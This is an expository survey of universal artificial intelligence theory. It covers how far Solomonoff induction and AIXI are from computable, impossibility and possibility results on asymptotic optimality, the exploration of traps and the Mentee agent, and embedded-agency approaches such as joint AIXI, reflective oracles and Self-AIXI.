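*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David et al., 2019) describes a learning problem that the standard axioms of set theory can prove neither solvable nor unsolvable. The learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, and must pick a finite set of those numbers whose probability is close to the highest any finite set can have. Whether this is possible depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers. The learner can be any mathematical function, computable or not, so the difficulty does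 not come from limits on computation. It does depend on a continuum of possible observations, so a learner whose instruments have finitely many readings would not face it.

### How far from computable the ideals are

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how often the question switches between "there is" and "for every". A program can answer the questions at the bottom. The question "Is there a step at which this program stops?" is one level up. Running the program can confirm a yes but never a no. A question above that is whether a program that prints a digit for each pair of twin primes keeps printing forever, which means that for every number *k* there is a step by which it has printed *k* digits. No finite run can confirm either answer.

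The levels can also be described using imaginary machines. A machine that could look up the answer to any halting question would solve everything on the first level, but it could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself. A machine that could look up those answers too would have the same limitation one level up, and so on. Limit-computable problems are those the first such machine can solve, and they are the hardest whose answers an ordinary computer can approach. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

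That paper and its companion, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), classify the main versions of both ideals by their computability.

| Ideal | How far from computable |
|---|---|
| Mixture's probability for a whole string | Not computable, but a program can approximate it from below |
| Mixture's probability for the next symbol | Limit computable, but no program can approximate it from below or from above |
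| Mixture that leaves out programs which stop printing | Not limit computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, nearly optimal | Limit computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, exactly optimal | Not computable; the proofs don't settle whether it is limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Not limit computable for some universal machines, even if only nearly optimal |
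| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition, nearly optimal | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition, exactly optimal | Not computable; the proofs don't settle whether it is limit computable |

The proof that exact AIXI is not computable is a diagonal argument that uses rewards. If AIXI were a program, an environment could run a copy of it, give no reward as long as the agent did what the copy does, and give the full reward at every step after the agent's first deviation. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from its current policy. But this environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it a fixed positive weight at the start, and no percept would lower that weight. The expected value of deviating would therefore be at least as large as that weight. Eventually it would exceed the expected value of continuing, so the program would not be choosing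 optimally and could not be AIXI.

Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because of ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of what two actions are worth. If one action is better, the estimates eventually separate and the choice settles. If the actions are worth exactly the same, the estimates can keep overtaking each other, and the program's choice can keep switching forever. Either choice would be optimal, but the program has no way to detect the tie.

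An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best action avoids this problem. It can, for instance, keep its current choice unless another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed amount. Because the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often. Leike and Hutter show that the margin can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent's expected reward approaches that of an exactly optimal agent.

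An infinite future adds another difficulty, because under some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture the environment may end when its program stops producing percepts. The original definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever, and whether a program continues forever is a second-level question. The definition also leads to odd choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever, the original AIXI takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward as it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Under this definition, AIXI takes the reward of 1, and a nearly optimal agent is limit computable.

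Leike and Hutter summarise these results by writing that AIXI is not limit computable, but their 2015 proofs establish this only for the original definition with an infinite future, using specially constructed universal machines. They repeat the claim in the journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), and describe their lower bounds as matching the upper bounds in most cases.

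### Whether an unreachable ideal can guide

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for prediction even though it is incomputable. The usual defence is that real systems can approximate it, and come closer as they get more resources. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this defence conflicts with another one that the method's supporters need.

The other defence concerns the choice of universal machine, or programming language. In one language, "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then all ones". In a contrived language it is the other way round, so after ten zeros the two versions of the mixture may make different predictions. The usual reply is that their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. This follows from a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because each version gives every string at least a fixed fraction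 of the probability that the other gives it.

Computable approximations have no such guarantee. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and this sequence can differ between priors. The two counting predictors from earlier show how predictions can stay apart, although neither is a serious attempt to approximate Solomonoff. After 1,000 alternating symbols, the simple counter gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half and the better counter gives it 0.998. Continuing the sequence will never bring their predictions together. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart for the general case. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

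So supporters can answer the objection about language by pointing to convergence, or the objection about incomputability by pointing to approximations, but they can't use both answers together. If they accepted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, all of these would fail to learn the same computable sequence, although the method was supposed to learn every computable sequence.

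One reply is that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's, and the approximation it runs is only a tool for estimating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an incomputable prior. He doubts that any physical agent can, since it seems plausible that physical agents can only represent and act on computable ones.

A more promising reply is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody shares its long-run behaviour. Computable versions of the mixture keep one of its strengths, because the constant limit on extra log loss holds for a weighted mixture over any list of predictors, and a program can compute such a mixture if it can run everything on the list. Anyone who has the computing power to run a longer list can therefore add predictors with only a small, known increase in that limit. Neth's argument shows that no computable list is complete, but a long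 list can still be useful. So the second horn of his dilemma, that an incomputable ideal is no use as a guide, is too strong. The first horn stands, because two people with different lists may never agree.

Sterkenburg accepts that the ideal offers some advice, but thinks it is little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". He also notes that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a computing limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so being an approximation is not by itself a reason to use a predictor. Results in practice depend on which hypotheses are included and how much weight each one gets, but the theory treats all universal machines as equally good.

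He applies this to a 2025 study of neural networks by Mingard and colleagues. They set a network's parameters at random and found that it was much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, with simplicity measured by a standard compression algorithm. They suggested that this bias helps explain why such networks generalise well, and saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting, but not the comparison with Solomonoff induction. A compression algorithm uses one particular notion of simplicity, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

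## Proofs that an acting agent can fail to learn its environment

An agent that acts sees only the results of what it does. With the safe and its 20-bit code, this only slows the agent down, because it can always try another code. But an agent may be unable to undo a wrong choice, or may wrongly conclude that another attempt is not worth making.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors, A and B, and whichever one it enters locks behind it. In World 1, the room behind A gives a reward of 1 every second forever, and the room behind B never gives any. In World 2, the rooms are swapped. The room without rewards is a trap, a state that an agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer do well.

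The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so it must choose the same way in both worlds. If it opens A with probability *p*, its expected reward per second is *p* in World 1 and 1 − *p* in World 2. These add up to 1, so no agent can expect more than one half in both worlds. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no data to compute with. A spectator who only guesses which room has the reward, and then sees the answer, makes at most one mistake.

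One second later, the agent knows which world it is in, and therefore everything about its environment, but perhaps too late to use that knowledge. An agent's regret is the reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, note that traps make the worst-case regret grow in proportion to time. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, rules out traps by assuming that an agent can get from every state to every other.

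### A standard that forgives the past

Without that assumption, one can still ask whether an agent eventually makes the best of its present position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned this into a definition. Let V(π, μ, h) be the reward that a policy π can expect in environment μ after the history *h*, and let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy could have from there. Later rewards count for less, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap

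V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

goes to zero in every environment of a given class as the history grows. The definition comes in several strengths:

- Strong: the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1.
- Weak: the average of the gap over the agent's life so far goes to zero. The agent may make bad mistakes forever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.
- In mean: the expected gap at each step goes to zero.

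The agent with the two doors meets the strong standard from its second step on, even if it is in the trap, because no other policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter regret that the standard allows this but think it unavoidable where mistakes can be permanent.

### How AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all such environments, and the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

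*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a much smaller class of hypotheses. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 before some step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second button always gives 0, and spreads the other half over all possible values of *i*, with 1/(2(*i*+1)(*i*+2)) for each. The reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before.

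At step 0, the second button works with probability 1/4. Trying it once and then keeping to the better button is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe button, so the agent has to explore. Suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every *i* up to 100, and the probability that the button will never work rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.46, so the agent will never try again. If the button starts to work at step 1,000, the agent will miss half of the available reward from then on.

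The agent has made no error in reasoning, because another attempt is a bad bet by its own probabilities. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that a Bayesian agent can fail in this way even when it considers only a finite list of deterministic environments and gives each one positive weight. The paper proposes optimism as a remedy, which means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. This works for any finite list.

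### Priors that freeze a policy

Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior, but some priors harm the agent far more than others. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a universal prior for any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small ε > 0. Under this prior, AIXI follows π for as long as the ordinary universal mixture gives π an expected value above ε. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

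1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. From the first deviation on, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Combine them into a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it is universal too.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The share of ν stays at 1/(1+ε).
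5. A deviation earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, while following π is worth more than ε.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the trap. It could test this belief only by deviating from π, which it will not do. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will also get a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. The trap deters only an agent that takes future rewards into account. With a horizon of one step, AIXI succeeds at the same task under any universal prior.

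Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime, under which every policy is equally good. Each program in the universal machine that defines this prior starts with a string of bits as long as the agent's life. These bits flip some of the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All such strings have equal weight, so on average no action makes any difference.

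### AIXI's claim to be the most intelligent agent

AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure only if both use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, using a version of the two doors. Whatever AIXI's prior, there is an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. One can then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. On the resulting measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With other choices of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

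No agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy, so this property does not set AIXI apart. If a rival ever acts differently from a given policy, some computable environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

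Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but ruling them out is difficult. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short extra program. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The program that lets the standard machine imitate the dogmatic one mainly has to describe π, so it is also short if π is simple. The proposal also requires someone to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution this required does not exist.

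AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only relative to a universal machine, and Genewein and colleagues' scale of intelligence has no definite upper end until someone chooses that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour. The proofs don't show that AIXI would behave foolishly if its machine were an ordinary programming language. Orseau's theorem is more serious because it holds for every choice of machine.

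### Which guarantees are possible

AIXI's failure leaves open whether other agents could succeed. Lattimore and Hutter studied all policies that don't randomise, acting in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and proved three impossibility results.

None of these policies is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function, which sets how much each future step counts, is computable. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down", because each would lower its value well below 0.5. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, its value never exceeds 0.5, while an agent that kept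 choosing "down" would have a value of at least 0.75.

No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof is a diagonal argument like the one for AIXI. It uses an environment that contains a copy of the policy and rewards every action except the one the policy takes.

The third result is that no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal for a far-sighted agent that gives the reward at step *k* a weight of 1/(*k*(*k*+1)). At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000, and at step 1,000,000, half lies beyond step 2,000,000. Finding out whether a long run of "down" leads to more reward can therefore take a fixed fraction of the agent's whole life, again and again.

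Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting, where the weight on reward shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if it were in the first listed environment that fits its history. At each step *k*, it also has a 1 in *k* chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log *k* steps. On average, it takes roughly a hundred random steps in the first million. Bursts keep occurring and eventually outlast any fixed horizon, so the agent will discover any rewarding sequence that it keeps missing. The agent is not computable, because no program can find the first environment that fits.

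### Agents that seek information

Random actions are a slow way to learn. Knowledge-seeking agents, which Orseau introduced, ignore ordinary rewards and choose the actions from which they expect to learn most. One version maximises the entropy of what it will observe, and another maximises the expected change in its probabilities for hypotheses. The two differ when the agent finds a coin it knows is fair. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the first version may go on tossing forever, while the second gains nothing from the coin and moves on. Leike and Hutter report that such agents learn their environment perfectly in the long run.

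Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines AIXI with knowledge-seeking. It normally maximises reward, but seeks knowledge for a while whenever it expects to gain more information than a slowly falling threshold. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, and these phases become rarer. Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable version of BayesExp. This is compatible with the diagonal argument, which applies only to computable policies.

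Thompson sampling is a simpler method, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how good the best policy is. In the example with the unreliable button, the agent will sooner or later draw an environment in which the button already works, and will try the button.

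This persistence can lose the agent a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues consider an agent with one button that almost always gives a reward and *n* others, one slightly better and the rest giving nothing. Suppose the first button gives 0.99 on average, the best gives 1, and there are 1,000 others. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent that stays with the first button loses 10 points of reward compared with always pressing the best one, while a Thompson sampler loses about 500.

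In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question whether a randomising agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that one could, with an agent called Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). The more Inq expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to begin one. Its chance of exploring goes to zero, so its value approaches the best possible, but it never stops exploring at a definite moment that an environment could exploit.

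| Agent | Asymptotic optimality | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Not even weak | Any fixed prior |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak | Deterministic environments and geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Weak | The agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | The agent has a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one |
| Inq | Strong | The agent's horizon has a fixed upper limit |

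Nobody has shown whether Inq's guarantee can extend to agents whose horizon grows without limit. All the positive results in the table concern the distant future, and none gives the time the agent will need.

Thompson sampling has a stronger guarantee in environments that Leike and colleagues call recoverable. In these environments, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy can switch to the best one and lose almost nothing from then on, with the loss shrinking to zero over time. The guarantee is that, for suitable discount functions, the average regret per step goes to zero. It doesn't apply to the two-door environment, which is not recoverable.

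### Why full exploration ends in ruin

An agent with one of these guarantees has no reason to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues point out that it has to explore them all, because they might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem about agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. If such an agent's true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1, then with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

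An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed computable plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability. The event can be the agent's own destruction.

1. The agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that it tried some plan only 20 times. Another computable environment looks exactly the same so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 21st attempt. The agent would keep missing that reward, so it would not be optimal in all computable environments.
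2. If a plan destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 per cent each time, the chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is below 0.7 per cent. As the number of attempts grows without limit, this chance goes to zero.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, where the event either happens or stops being available in a fixed share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues say that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way, even in an environment with a heaven.

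The paper calls an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. It argues that a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, so losing this ability means losing many others. However, the term implies more than the theorem proves, because destruction would also become inaccessible if someone put a secure fence around the only cliff, and the agent might lose little else.

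The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that explores this much will also make every accessible discovery, unless an accident puts that discovery out of reach first. Both conclusions follow from refusing to rule out any computable environment. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. Watching other things fall can't rule out a computable environment in which he is an exception, though most people would say it settles the question. An agent that assumes there are no such exceptions can learn about cliffs from a safe distance, but it never tests that assumption at the edge.

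AIXI's tendency to stop exploring therefore looks less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable, since AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent has to leave some possibilities untested to survive in a world with accessible traps.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor, possibly a human, and otherwise maximises expected reward. They prove that its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of it handing over control goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's horizon has a fixed limit and that its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy.

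In an experiment, Mentee moved around a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, but it is designed to use such knowledge.

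Mentee can still walk into a trap by mistake while pursuing rewards. It is guaranteed to do as well as its mentor, but not to find the best policy. If the mentor always avoids a certain door, Mentee may never learn what is behind it, even if the room holds large rewards.

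## What happens to AIXI when it is part of the environment

AIXI's hypotheses are all computer programs, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it. If someone nevertheless built AIXI into a robot, a program that simulated the whole world would have to compute AIXI's actions, which is impossible. The learning problem is therefore not realizable, meaning that the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

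Even when AIXI is part of its environment, its mixture's log loss still stays within a constant of that of any computable predictor, whatever produces the data. But *Embedded Agency* points out that when no hypothesis is true, the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or fail to match actual frequencies, and the learner may misjudge hidden quantities or causes.

A fair coin can produce these swings. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time or that it lands heads one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is not unusual, and it gives odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. Later the surplus will reverse, and the learner will become just as sure of the other one. Throughout,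 it predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses, but it never settles on either.

For an agent that acts, the position is worse, because the known proofs that AIXI or its variants choose well all assume realizability.

### Anvils, trades and equals

The best-known objection to an embedded AIXI is that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Like Alexei, the video-game player, AIXI can consider hypotheses in which events in its environment change its rewards, but none in which they change the process that picks its actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, add that AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that people will update its code to give it new sensors.

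AIXI can't plan to alter itself, because its formula assumes that the same maximisation will pick all its later actions. A game from online debates about AIXI shows how this can make it lose reward. A robot holds goods worth $1 and a trader holds goods worth $100. The trader reads the robot's first few memory registers and will swap only if they contain a simple program that is certain to hand over the $1 goods. A robot that runs a resource-limited version of AIXI controls only its output register, so it can never put that program in place, however often it plays, whereas a short hand-written program wins every time.

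AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself. If two AIXIs play against each other, each faces an environment that no program can compute. AIXI considers only computable environments, so neither has a true hypothesis about its opponent.

Defenders of AIXI replied that it could learn many of the relevant facts from experience. Its hypotheses include worlds in which the agent's output stops having any effect after a certain event. AIXI could learn that all its influence passes through a robot's arm, and that a robot with a crushed arm gets no reward. It would then avoid the anvil without believing that the anvil could end its reasoning. Defenders also pointed out that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly did fine. Critics answered that people feel pain, and that those who don't often injure themselves badly. However, a designer could lower AIXI's reward whenever the robot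 is in danger.

One proposal is for engineers to interfere harmlessly with the robot's circuits, so that it sometimes does something AIXI did not choose. A variant of AIXI that recomputes what it would have chosen can treat the interference as part of the environment's laws. It can then infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. This seems a good answer to the anvil problem, provided the robot learns this before a fatal accident. It is less help with self-improvement, because observing the effects of damage is easier than predicting the choices of a much more capable successor.

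### Treating actions as data

Wyeth (2025) reports that he could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, so he investigated the question with Hutter. Their paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), studies the most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world. They write the agent's actions and percepts as one string and apply Solomonoff's mixture to all of it. They call the agent that plans with these predictions joint AIXI.

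Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and learns only from percepts, while joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose that two hypotheses have equal weight. Under one, the agent presses button A 90 per cent of the time and a lamp is on. Under the other, it presses A 10 per cent of the time and the lamp is off. Once the agent has pressed A, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, so the agent expects to see the lamp on, even though the button isn't connected to the lamp. If a lit lamp brings a reward, joint AIXI will press A. This is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes.

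An agent that predicts its own actions can develop a bad habit because of those predictions. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects disaster if it goes right, so it always goes left and never learns whether the right path is good.

### The copying environment

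Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept is a single bit equal to the action just taken. The bit is also the reward, so the agent only has to learn that 1 is rewarded and 0 isn't. If the actions are 0, 1 and 1, the string of actions and percepts is 001111. A person would notice the doubling within a few rounds.

Ordinary AIXI learns the copying rule easily because the rule is one of its simplest hypotheses. Joint AIXI also needs hypotheses about the actions. If a program generates the actions, a slightly longer program generates the whole string, and Solomonoff's bound applies. But joint AIXI's actions don't come from any process in its hypothesis class, and Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about them. They therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

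In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved a theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence. It implies that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns the copying rule. The probability joint AIXI gives to the correct copy falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so its log loss on the percepts grows without limit.

Solomonoff's bound does not prevent this, because it limits only the combined loss on actions and percepts. The hypothesis "coin tosses, each repeated once" gives the string a probability of 2^(−1,000) after 1,000 rounds, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. If the mixture loses fewer than 1,000 bits on the actions, it can lose the difference on the percepts and still stay within the bound.

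A small correction, normalisation, removes the failure. Some hypotheses in the mixture may stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. If the mixture gives the correct copy 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, as long as the percepts never stop. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions.

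Together, the two theorems make the failure look milder. In the copying environment, the uncorrected mixture assigns almost all the probability missing from the correct bit to the string being about to end, and it does not keep favouring the wrong bit.

The positive theorem is still much weaker than the guarantees for ordinary AIXI. It puts no limit on the number of errors, and it doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to those, but they leave the question open.

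Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions. It may never produce the action sequences that mislead it. But an agent that always chose 0 in the copying environment could predict every percept and never learn that choosing 1 is rewarded. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, so the common belief that it fails remains unproved.

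### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. The diagonal argument is an obstacle to this, and a game called matching pennies shows how to get around it. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, so neither ever moves. Nor could an infallible adviser give each player a definite prediction of the other's move. Player 1 would copy the prediction and player 2 would do the opposite, so one of the two predictions would have to be false.

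In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an adviser that avoids the contradiction. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as "Will this program output heads with a probability above one half?" It must answer yes if the probability is higher than the stated number and no if lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. In matching pennies, the oracle works as follows.

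1. Player 1 asks whether player 2 will show heads with a probability above one half. It shows heads after a yes and tails after a no.
2. Player 2 asks the same question about player 1, but shows tails after a yes and heads after a no.
3. Suppose player 2's probability of heads is above one half. Then player 1 always gets a yes and shows heads. Player 2 therefore always gets a yes too and shows tails, so its probability of heads is 0, which contradicts the assumption.
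4. Suppose it is below one half. Then player 1 always shows tails, and player 2 always shows heads, which is again a contradiction.
5. Player 2's probability must therefore be exactly one half, and so must player 1's, since otherwise player 2 would always make the same move. If the oracle answers both questions by tossing a fair coin, each player shows heads half of the time and no answer breaks the rules.

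The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The same method also blocks Putnam's argument. A program can query the oracle about which symbol the program is more likely to print and then print the other one, but the oracle answers at random, so the program prints each symbol half of the time.

AIXI can use such an oracle too. Its hypotheses become all programs with access to the oracle, and the best policy for a mixture of these hypotheses is itself such a program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how the oracle handles ties, which prevent an ordinary program from always choosing optimally. To compare two actions worth 0.7 and 0.4, the agent writes a program that prints "first" with probability ½(0.7 − 0.4 + 1) = 0.65,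 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If the actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half, so the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

### What reflective AIXI gains and what it still lacks

This solved the grain of truth problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. One small example, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but defect permanently after any earlier defection. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. For large classes, though,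 several theorems suggested that this might be impossible.

With a reflective oracle, the class can include every computable strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved that the class of an agent with this oracle still contains a true hypothesis when the environment includes other agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues later proved that ordinary Bayesian players converge to approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games with known payoffs. If the players don't know the game, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling, since a purely Bayesian player may decide that exploring is too dangerous.

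Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because its oracle is limit computable. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. *Embedded Agency* also describes major limitations in agents of this kind. One difficulty is that many different reflective oracles exist and the theory doesn't single one out. The convergence proofs require all players to consult the same one, which is a strong assumption about agents that have never met.

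### Agents that predict their own choices

An agent with a reflective oracle can represent itself, but it can still plan like AIXI, by searching through every possible future. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which searches much less. It predicts its own later actions the same way it predicts percepts, then picks the action that looks best if it goes on to behave as predicted. This keeps the first maximum in AIXI's formula and replaces the later ones with averages over predicted actions. A chess player does something similar when she considers one move carefully and trusts herself to play sensibly afterwards.

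Self-AIXI has its own realizability requirement, which is that the policies it considers must include an optimal one. The original framework does not specify this class of policies, so Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define it. Self-AIXI is also limited by keeping its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it cannot use its own actions as evidence of how other agents will act.

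*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, removes that separation. Its agents hold hypotheses about whole universes, each including the agent, the environment and any other agents. Like joint AIXI, they treat their own actions as evidence. Unlike joint AIXI's hypothesis class, theirs is proven to contain the true universe, because the construction adds a reflective oracle. The class still includes every computable universe.

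The difference matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gains it a point whatever the other does, and both copies end up with 1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

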